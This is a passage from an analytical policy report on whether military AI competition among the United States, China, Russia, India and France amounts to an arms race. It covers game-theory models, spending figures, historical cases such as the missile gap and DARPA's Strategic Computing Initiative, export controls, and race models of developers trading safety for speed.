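Both states like mutual restraint best, but A will hold back only if it trusts B enough. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back earns A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1 points. Building earns it an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2 points, so holding back is better if *p* is more than one half.

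In the second game, the prisoner's dilemma, each state's favourite outcome is to be the only one with the weapon.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now building earns A 2*p* + 2 points and holding back earns 2*p* + 1, so building is better by one point however much A trusts B. The same is true for B, so both build and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Reassurance can solve the stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the states also need to change the payoffs, or to face the same choice repeatedly so that each can punish the other later.

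Jervis thought that fear of being exploited was the main driver of the security dilemma. If being the only state without the weapon were a catastrophe worth −7 points instead of 1, A would hold back in the stag hunt only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that B would too. When Americans debated the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters thought that catastrophe would then be "all but certain". The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar claim about AI in a passage quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025): "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage." Anyone who believes that would need to trust the rival a great deal before recommending restraint.

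In game theory terms, military AI probably involves more than one game. Governments will buy office software whatever their rivals do, but it threatens those rivals so little that there is hardly a dilemma. Drone guidance in Ukraine looks like a prisoner's dilemma, because each army does better with it whether or not the enemy has it. Handing command over to machines may be closer to a stag hunt. Senior American officers say they want humans in control, and *PLA Daily* insists that a commander must make the final decision. If both sides mean it, each would hold back as long as it was sure the other would too. But this is hard to verify, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not its software waits for approval.

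Governments can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo favoured building after considering what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It omitted the possibility that neither would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. In his memo, Hegseth similarly weighed the risk of moving too slowly against the risk of imperfect AI, but did not consider whether rivals might agree to slow down.

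### Does the spending show an arms race?

Two countries can be caught in a security dilemma without being in an arms race. Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which at least two countries of roughly comparable strength, whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other, raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time. The increases must result from their military rivalry, not domestic pressure. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, which may reach 20 or 25. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for an unusually rapid build-up.

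The table applies this test to the five countries. The totals and growth rates for the United States, China and Russia come from SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. India's are also SIPRI figures, as reported in Udaipur Times' *Global military spending spikes by 2.9%, India Among Top 5* (2026). France ranks ninth in the world on SIPRI's list, but the table uses the yearly average from France's own spending plan.

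| Country | Military spending, 2025 | Change from 2024 | A public figure for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | −7.5% | About $1.8 billion in 2024, unclassified |
| China | $336 billion (estimate) | +7.4% | $535.5 million in contract notices for 2023 and 2024 |
| Russia | $190 billion (estimate) | +5.9% | None |
| India | $92.1 billion | +8.9% | About $56 million a year, planned in 2019 |
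| France | About €62 billion a year planned for 2024–2030 | No comparable figure | More than €2 billion in total by 2030 |

None of the four growth rates reaches 10 per cent, and American spending fell. The fall came as President Trump halted new financial military aid to Ukraine, according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze*, so it does not mean that American forces were shrinking. China's and India's spending grew faster than Wallace's normal rate, but not fast enough to pass his test.

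The AI figures are not comparable. The American one is a budget, the French and Indian ones are plans covering different years, and the Chinese one counts only public notices that state a price. Wages also differ, so the same sum pays for more engineers in India than in the United States. Estimates for a single country also vary by source. Bloomberg Government found $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, but the Pentagon's own AI request for 2021 was about $800 million, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

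Scharre argued against the term "arms race" using the larger of those two numbers, $5 billion, which was only about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. When he spoke to Rodriguez, he put the share at about 1 per cent and said, "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority." He thought the Pentagon's real priority was the F-35 fighter, whatever its leaders said about AI.

Scharre sees a contest over adoption instead. He thought American laboratories might be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but that the US military was at least five years behind those American laboratories, so their lead would make little difference. The military's slow approval of software supports his point. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release, but *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software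 for their networks. GenAI.mil opened two months after the interview, so the military is probably much less far behind in office work than Scharre thought.

The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or roughly 31 per cent a year, which is above Wallace's highest threshold. But his thresholds are for a country's whole military budget, and spending on almost any new technology grows fast at first because it starts from a low base. The 2027 request is stronger evidence of a race. It totalled $1.5 trillion, more than 50 per cent above SIPRI's figure for 2025, and included $54.6 billion (3.6 per cent) for autonomous warfare. If Congress had approved all of it, US military spending would easily have grown fast enough to meet Wallace's threshold, but for this to count as a race, China or another rival would also have had to speed up at the same time.

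Budgets may also be the wrong way to measure whether countries are racing. Cai and Zhang argue that cheap copying lets latecomers catch up without the huge spending of earlier arms races, so countries could compete intensely over software while spending little. Scharre partly agrees. He thinks armed forces could end up in an "arms race in speed", using "arms race" as biologists do, to describe predators and prey that keep evolving in response to each other.

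Other critics reject the arms race metaphor altogether. CEPA, a Washington think tank, objects that AI is not a weapon, and an article in Lawfare argues that a race implies a finish line. The term matters less than whether the five countries meet Wallace's definition. On the figures for 2025 they did not, though the American request shows how quickly that could change.

### Which programmes answered a rival?

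Wallace's definition also requires rivalry to be the cause, so it matters why each programme began. The Third Offset Strategy and Project Maven both came before China's national AI plan of 2017, so the dates do not fit Courtney's account of the Pentagon's AI policy as a response to that plan.

China's plan probably made later American efforts larger and more urgent. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" and called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Replicator programme is an even clearer response to China, but it was meant to offset China's larger numbers, not to match a Chinese AI programme.

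Hegseth's memo describes AI as a race and, in a paragraph on software architecture, as an "arms race", but its public text names no rival country. He wrote that the race was "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. Much of the pressure therefore comes from American companies, which keep releasing models that the Pentagon does not want to miss. The Pentagon would probably have bought chatbots for its office staff even if China had none.

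In requesting software to track ships and counter American satellites, the PLA is responding to a rival, but to ships and satellites that the United States would have with or without AI. China's use of AI for surveillance and economic growth has domestic causes.

Russia is the best example of a country developing military AI in response to an adversary. Putin said in 2020 that Russia needed military AI to counter American and NATO advantages, but the AI that Russia now uses most is a response to Ukrainian jamming. As Ukrainian forces jam more drones, Russian engineers have more reason to add AI guidance, and Russian jamming gives Ukrainian engineers the same reason. This wartime contest is with Ukraine, which is not one of the five countries in this report.

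France built up AMIAD and turned to Mistral mainly for independence, and would probably have done so without any new Russian or Chinese programme. India's border alarms are meant to detect armed infiltrators, and its interest in drones grew after it fought Pakistan in 2025. In all five countries, officials more often respond to a rival's existing forces, or to the technology itself, than to a particular AI programme abroad.

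### The missile gap

American officials have badly misjudged a rival's strength before. In the late 1950s many believed the Soviet Union had a lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), known as the "missile gap". In 1960 the CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The US Air Force expected 200, and the Army and Navy 50, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an intelligence memo. Their forecasts for 1963 ranged from 200 to 700.

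In September 1961, with much better information, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The Air Force forecast had been at least eight times too high, and even the Army and Navy's was at least double. Daniel Ellsberg, a former presidential adviser on nuclear war, later wrote that the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs and the United States about forty. The United States was ahead on either Soviet figure. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) attributes the figure of four to the 1961 estimate, but the September document gives 10 to 25.

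The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) admits that the estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. It blames the impression that Soviet rockets and spaceflights made on analysts, politicians and the public from 1957. The CIA was defending its own record, but the explanation is plausible, since one spectacular success can make a large hidden force seem likely. Self-interest may also have played a part, since the Air Force, which would operate most of America's own ICBMs, gave the highest estimates, and the services that competed with it for money gave the lowest.

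According to the Bulletin's article, the American build-up sped up the arrival of missiles that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. The article also discusses the Manhattan Project, which American scientists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb, although Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Given what the scientists knew, they were still right to hurry, according to the article. People can therefore have good reasons to believe in a race that does not exist.

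AI is even easier to misjudge, because analysts cannot measure the quality of software by counting, as they could with launchers to correct the missile estimates. Missy Cummings, an AI expert cited in the article, warns that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily, and that rivals may then spend heavily trying to copy abilities that nobody has. Observers can also underestimate a rival. In 2022 the same article reassured readers that the United States and its allies dominated chips, talent and the most influential research. Three years later, Scharre assumed that Chinese laboratories were only six to twelve months behind.

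### Is the race a story told in Washington?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has studied talk of an AI race for almost a decade. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the risks of such talk but accepted that it partly reflected real changes, such as China's new ambitions. He has since criticised a narrower claim, that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to dominate the world, concluding that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

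He and Kristy Loke set out the evidence in The Wire China. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is close, and that the country's leaders have not made it a national goal. The government has made no investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project and mainly wants companies to use AI to make the economy more productive.

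Some American promoters of the race story stand to gain from it financially. That doesn't make their claims false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence. The article in Transformer, whose writer has worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the subject, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

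Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is much stronger for AGI than for military AI. Xi has told the PLA to build an "intelligent military system", and its units have issued thousands of AI-related requests. China's position on AGI may be changing too, as its five-year plan of March 2026 includes a cautious promise to "explore development paths" for general AI. The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the race is real. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

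Another reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that officials who believe in a race act as if there were one. According to Transformer, senior Biden administration officials told reporters they had planned every step to stop China from getting ahead in AI. The administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American politicians use the race as an argument against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules.

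Jervis explained how such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If a hunter says he doubts the others, they become more likely to doubt him, and it then makes sense for everyone to leave the hunt. In the stag hunt above, each speech about winning a race lowers the other side's *p*. This may already have happened to some extent. In 2025 the American government published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended a meeting in Shanghai, reported that a Chinese participant there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

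One remark at a conference is weak evidence of a change in Chinese policy. Believing in a race also does not determine what a government will do. The Biden administration used the idea of a race to justify keeping advanced chips from China. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, used it to argue that Chinese AI should run on American chips, because in his view winning meant that the world would depend on American technology. Members of Congress have heard warnings about losing to China for years, but none of their committees has offered more than a small fraction of what the Pentagon requested for autonomous warfare.

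## Could the competition speed up AI development?

Rivalry can make armed forces adopt existing AI sooner without making AI any better. GenAI.mil gave millions of Pentagon staff access to chatbots within months, but Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had built those models for the public and would have kept improving them without military users. Competition between governments would speed up AI development itself only if it changed what the leading laboratories can do or want to do, so that the best model in 2028, for example, was better than it would otherwise have been.

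Governments could speed up AI development by paying for research, promising to buy the results, helping companies build data centres, relaxing regulation or sharing data from wars. Competition can also slow development through secrecy, export controls and fear of theft. Most of the evidence is American because the United States has the leading AI companies and the largest military budget.

### The 30-day rule

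Hegseth's order that new models reach the forces within 30 days of public release is mainly about adoption. But the Department of War memo makes this speed a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that delivers updates slowly could lose military business. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for defence contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, tells them to expect much faster development cycles and contracts that depend partly on how often they update their products.

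However, the rule rewards speed only after a model is finished, because the 30 days begin when the company releases it to the public. A company might even delay a public release until its military version is ready. Holland & Knight's lawyers also think suppliers may need a separate military product to meet the Pentagon's security standards. Building one would occupy engineers who could otherwise work on the next model.

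Military users could help development a little by reporting faults, since Hegseth wants feedback "within days not years". But the companies already get feedback from far more civilians using much the same models. The rule may not speed up adoption as much as Hegseth hopes, because the services have been slow to approve software for their networks.

### Military money beside private investment

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to $740 billion in data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026, about three-quarters of what the United States spends on defence in a year. Amazon planned to invest $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The table compares the four companies' total with some of the military sums from earlier sections.

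| Military spending or plan | Amount | Compared with $740 billion |
|---|---|---|
| US request for autonomous warfare, 2027 | $54.6 billion | 7.4% |
| Senate appropriators' offer for the same group | $3 billion | 0.4% |
| French plan for defence AI, total to 2030 | More than €2 billion | About 0.3% |
| Pentagon's unclassified AI spending, 2024 | $1.8 billion | 0.2% |
| Pentagon's agreements with four AI developers, maximum | $0.8 billion | 0.1% |
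| Chinese military AI contracts with a public price, 2023–24 | $0.5 billion | 0.07% |

The four companies would spend the whole $54.6 billion in about 27 days, and the Senate's $3 billion in a day and a half. According to guidance collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), they raised their planned spending for 2026 by about $80 billion between January and October, which is more than the Pentagon asked for.

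These comparisons are rough. Not all of the companies' investment is for AI, and much of the AI spending pays for running existing models for customers, not for developing new ones. The military figure is even less about AI, because most of it was for drones. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) calls the $54.6 billion apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, but Congress was on course to fund only a small part of it.

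The Pentagon could make up some of the difference by moving money within its budget. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in June that if Congress rejected the extra funds, the department would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to protect funding for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). He conceded that it still could not "buy as much or move as fast".

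Guaranteed military demand is also small for the leading AI companies, which already have civilian customers. It matters more to a start-up that makes software for coordinating drone swarms, because armies are almost the only buyers. In such fields, military competition probably speeds up development.

### How much private research does defence money bring?

Even a small amount of public money could matter if it led companies to spend more of their own, which economists call "crowding in". Public spending can also replace private spending, which is called "crowding out". For example, if the state hires engineers whom companies would have employed, total research hardly changes.

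In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen measured which effect is stronger. They used data from 1987 to 2009 on 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. They also followed French firms from 1980 to 2015.

Governments may favour industries that are already growing, or rescue those in decline, so a simple comparison of public and private research would be misleading. The economists therefore looked for changes in public research funding that had little to do with an industry's prospects. Defence research budgets rise and fall with wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government. In the United States they grew under President Reagan, shrank after the Cold War and grew again after the attacks of September 2001. These swings affect aerospace much more than textiles, because aerospace relies more on military funding.

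The economists predicted each industry's defence funding by multiplying its country's total defence research spending by the industry's expected share, which they estimated from American and French data. These predictions did not depend on how well the industry was doing in that country. The economists then used changes in the predictions to estimate how strongly public money affected companies' own research a year later.

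On average, a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research by 5 to 6 per cent. If *R* is an industry's private research spending and *S* its public funding, the result for a small change is:

extra private research ≈ 0.52 × (*R* ÷ *S*) × extra public funding

In 2002, for example, the American aerospace industry received about $3.03 billion in public funding for defence research. The economists estimate that this funding led to $1.95 billion of additional private research, or 64 cents for every public dollar.

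Drones are similar enough to other aircraft for a rough calculation. If the Pentagon spent all of the Senate's $3 billion on research by companies, the companies would add about $1.9 billion of their own, for a total equal to 0.7 per cent of the $740 billion. If it spent the full request of $54.6 billion this way, companies would add about $35 billion, for a total of about $90 billion, or 12 per cent. That would greatly increase research, but mainly research on drones. The $90 billion is an upper limit, because the Pentagon meant to use part of the money to buy equipment.

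In percentage form, the estimate gives implausible results for frontier AI, where private spending is hundreds of times larger than military spending. If the four companies' investment counted as research, a 10 per cent rise in the Pentagon's $1.8 billion, or $180 million, would bring in about $38 billion of private money. The estimate is an average across industries as different as chemicals and wholesale trade, and most of the data is from before the AI boom.

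Crowding out is also more likely when skilled people are scarce. In his memo, Hegseth orders the whole department to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists. Many of those people would otherwise work on AI in a company, so hiring them shifts existing research to the department more than it adds new research. The same applies to advanced chips if manufacturers cannot make enough for everyone.

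Public research money in one country also raised private research in the same industry abroad. For instance, when American defence funding for chemicals grew, German chemical companies did more research. A government that funds research to get ahead may therefore help other countries advance. China is not an OECD member, so these data cannot show whether it benefits as much as an ally.

American defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004. Moretti and colleagues estimate that this raised annual productivity growth across the economy by only 0.005 of a percentage point. They did not compare defence research with other kinds of public research, and they caution that those might do more for innovation.

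### What a billion dollars bought in the 1980s

The Pentagon has tried to speed up AI in response to a foreign rival before. In 1983 the rival was Japan, an American ally whose government was paying for a national computer project called the Fifth Generation. That year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years trying to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think.

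*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how two officials sold the programme. Robert Kahn, who conceived it, mainly wanted to support American computer research. His boss, Robert Cooper, linked it to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japan. Cooper also insisted on military products, because he thought politicians would not pay for the research without them. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists three such products: robotic vehicles for the army, software to help the navy manage battles, and the "pilot's associate", an assistant for air force pilots.

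DARPA planned to develop chips, computers and AI software together, so that progress in each would help the others. The results were uneven.

| Part of the programme | Result |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition and language software | Met or exceeded the goals of 1983 |
| Battle management | Gave the navy two useful planning systems |
| DART, a program for planning military transport | Helped American forces in the 1991 Gulf War |
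| Computers with many processors working in parallel | Worked, but were hard to program for most tasks |
| Pilot's associate | Produced some useful parts before DARPA cancelled it |
| Robotic vehicle | DARPA cancelled it because computer vision lagged behind; university research continued |
| General-purpose expert system, meant to reason from specialists' rules | Never worked as a single system |

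The programme did not achieve machine intelligence. Its planners had assumed that they could schedule advances in several technologies and then fit them together. The robotic vehicle needed software that could make sense of what its cameras recorded, and spending more on faster computers did not produce that software. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management plan, none of which lasted long. Budget cuts and rapid turnover of managers made matters worse. By the end of the 1980s DARPA was moving its effort to high-performance computing, where it was making more progress.

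DARPA also left computer networks out of the programme at first, and the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, took the lead in funding them. Bowen's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no financial support, and asks what would have happened if the programme had backed networking instead of AI. The comparison somewhat overstates what unfunded research achieved, because the web runs on the internet, which grew out of earlier DARPA work. But it is a fair warning that a government in a hurry may pick the wrong technology.

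It is also unclear whether the programme won the race with Japan that had helped to justify it. The American lead in AI grew during the decade, but Japan was a weaker rival than it had seemed, as the Soviet Union had been in the missile gap. Even some of the programme's supporters thought Japan had been on the wrong track from the start.

Roland and Shiman still conclude that the programme probably spent its money as effectively as any other government research programme. They were somewhat independent of DARPA, which commissioned the history but never gave them full access to its records and withdrew its funding before they finished.

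A similar sum would have much less influence today. Adjusted for inflation, the $1 billion is worth perhaps $2 billion to $3 billion, which the four companies now invest in less than two days. In 1983 the AI industry was small enough for one agency to steer much of its research. The Pentagon can still steer research on military swarms or jam-resistant guidance, but probably not on language models.

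### Data centres, power and regulation

A government can influence far more money by making it easier for companies to spend their own. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) is the clearest attempt to do this in the name of rivalry. In its opening statement, President Trump wrote that competitors were racing to exploit AI and that national security therefore required "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

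The AI Action Plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international policy (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). Under the plan, agency heads were told to review the Biden administration's AI policies and regulations and revoke any that might hold back American innovation (GRIP, *White House unveils AI Action Plan entitled Winning the Race*). The infrastructure part includes faster permits for data centres and the power plants that supply them.

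Hegseth's memo applies the same approach to the armed forces. He promised to help set technical standards for secure data centres and to support the computing platform of the Genesis Mission, a government programme that Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The mission could contribute directly to AI development, because it gives scientists computing power and data for building specialised models. But Hegseth's plan for computing power relies heavily on the data centres that private companies are building.

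The government has also cited military needs in court to defend the gas turbines at Grok's data centre. If courts accept such arguments, companies could build power supplies that local objections would otherwise delay or stop.

It is hard to tell how much any of this has sped up AI. According to Fitzgerald, the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Based on his figures, they spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when the Action Plan was only weeks old, which was nearly half of their spending for all of 2024. The boom therefore began before the plan could have had much effect.

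Revoking regulations can speed up development only if they were slowing it down. The United States had few binding rules for AI developers, and Trump had already revoked Biden's main executive order on AI six months before the plan appeared. Faster permits and more electricity are more likely to help, because a company with money and chips still needs a building and power to train a model.

### Data from wars

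Combat data helps some kinds of AI much more than others. It helps drone guidance most, because civilian companies cannot easily film camouflaged vehicles on a battlefield and because fighting shows within minutes whether the software worked. Combat data probably explains some of Ukraine's progress in recognising targets from further away.

Language models learn mainly from text and computer code, so millions of hours of drone video would add little to their general abilities. American companies also cannot put classified combat records into models they sell to the public, so Hegseth can use that data mainly to adapt existing models to military work.

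### Secrecy and chip controls

Secrecy can slow research as well as restrict data. Critics of defence research, whose case Moretti and colleagues summarise, argue that civilian companies cannot build on secret results. Some historians add that wars hold back new technology because armies at war prefer to buy what they already trust. Drones in the Ukraine war are a strong counterexample, though both sides started with cheap civilian parts whose designs were not secret.

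The United States tries to slow China's AI development with export controls. It restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent these chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

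The effect could be large. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That is one company's forecast, and enforcement may be incomplete, since the military-linked universities described in section 3 obtained Nvidia chips despite earlier restrictions.

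Over a longer period, the controls may have the opposite effect. Customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia turn to Chinese chip makers such as Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better designs and factories. Some of the Chinese military's suppliers may already be switching (section 3). Chinese developers also have more reason to look for methods that need fewer chips. Developers elsewhere can learn from these methods because companies such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights.

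The controls therefore probably slow Chinese AI for some years. Whether they slow AI worldwide depends on how soon China can make competitive chips in large numbers. If China succeeds, American efforts to protect the US lead will have helped create a second major source of computing power.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026, reports emerged that fear of China had led the American government to ask American AI laboratories to stop some of their research. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the discussions had begun that summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough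 compute.

VandeHei writes that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results and use them to break encryption. The New York Times named OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies the NSA had asked to pause. On 5 December, both companies said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that the findings posed no immediate threat.

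*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency was disputing reports of a requested pause. The NSA's denial and VandeHei's account may partly concern different things, because a pause in one branch of mathematics would leave most AI research unaffected.

VandeHei also claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but he does not name them or explain why. If he is right, the government has a national security reason to restrain the same companies that its Action Plan tells agencies to free from restrictions. When a rival can steal research, each discovery becomes more dangerous to whoever made it, and more valuable discoveries carry greater danger.

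### Which routes matter at today's scale?

The routes that affect private investment matter most because there is so much of it. One per cent of the four companies' planned spending is $7.4 billion, about four times what the Pentagon openly spent on AI in 2024. In October Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, Fitzgerald reports. That cut was larger than the amount the Senate offered for autonomous warfare. Where slow permits or power connections cause delays, speeding them up could therefore speed up AI development more than any likely increase in the defence budget.

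Commercial competition would drive most of this investment even without a military rival. In the third quarter, all of the four companies except Microsoft spent more on buildings, equipment and other investments than their operations brought in. They are taking that risk mainly because they fear losing customers to one another, and military orders worth a few hundred million dollars are too small to explain it.

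Rivalry may have a larger effect by discouraging governments from regulating AI. If the United States would otherwise have limited the training of frontier models or required long tests before their release, fear of China speeds up AI by as much as those measures would have slowed it. This effect is impossible to measure because nobody knows which laws Congress would have passed. American politicians use China as an argument against regulation, but many of them would oppose regulation anyway. Section 10 examines what such choices mean for safety.

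Public money would become more important if private investment fell. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology shares, lost more than $1 trillion in market value on 30 October, partly because of worries about AI spending. If investors stopped paying for new data centres, companies could ask the government for financial support, and their most obvious argument would be the race with China.

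## Does racing lead states and companies to accept more risk?

An AI developer who fears that a rival will finish first may do less testing, because testing takes time. Researchers have built mathematical models of this problem since 2013. In their models, racing increases danger under some conditions but not others. There is less evidence from real governments and companies, and most of it comes from the Pentagon's dealings with AI suppliers in 2026.

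### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

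A team gets 1 point if it wins and its AI works. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. At *e* = 0 the teams do not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much capability matters. If µ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

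Take two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1, where neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both choose the same safety level *s*. If one team then lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 per cent. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* points on average, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 points. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = 0.5. Neither team can then do better by changing its choice alone, and the probability of disaster at this point, called a Nash equilibrium, is 50 per cent.

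Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for three levels of knowledge.

| What the teams know | Safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ ÷ *en* | 1 − µ ÷ *en* |
| Only their own capability, *x* | *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*µ ÷ [(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ ÷ *e* for the winner, where Δ is its lead over the second team | 1 − µ ÷ [*e*(*n* + 1)] |

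These formulas apply when µ is small. When µ is larger, some or all teams choose complete safety, and the formulas for the risk are longer. The next table shows how the risk changes in the two-team example, using whichever formula applies.

| Case | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
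| Half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams raise the danger because each has less chance of winning. A team that cuts corners then endangers fewer of the wins it would have had anyway, but gains the same extra chance of winning. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

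Enmity between teams raises the risk of disaster because it makes losing worse. Knowing each other's capabilities can also raise it, because teams may discover that they are close. Suppose two bitter rivals have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. If each knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.4. If both know both numbers, it goes no higher than 0.1, which gives it a score of 0.7 that the other team can match only by taking no precautions. The risk rises from 60 to 90 per cent. But if the weaker team's capability is 0.1, the same knowledge lets the stronger team choose a safety level of 0.7, and the risk falls to 30 per cent.

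### When does it help to know about a rival?

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the model to two states and adds luck, so the state with the higher score no longer always wins. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the probability is 62 per cent if *m* is 5 and 99 per cent if *m* is 50.

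When luck plays a large part in who wins, cutting corners on safety gains little, so both states are careful. Telling each state how capable the other is also tends to make the race safer, because a state that is far behind has less reason to gamble. When a small lead decides who wins, sharing this information raises the risk, because close rivals gamble more and this outweighs the caution of states that are far behind. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge only if *m* was above about 6.

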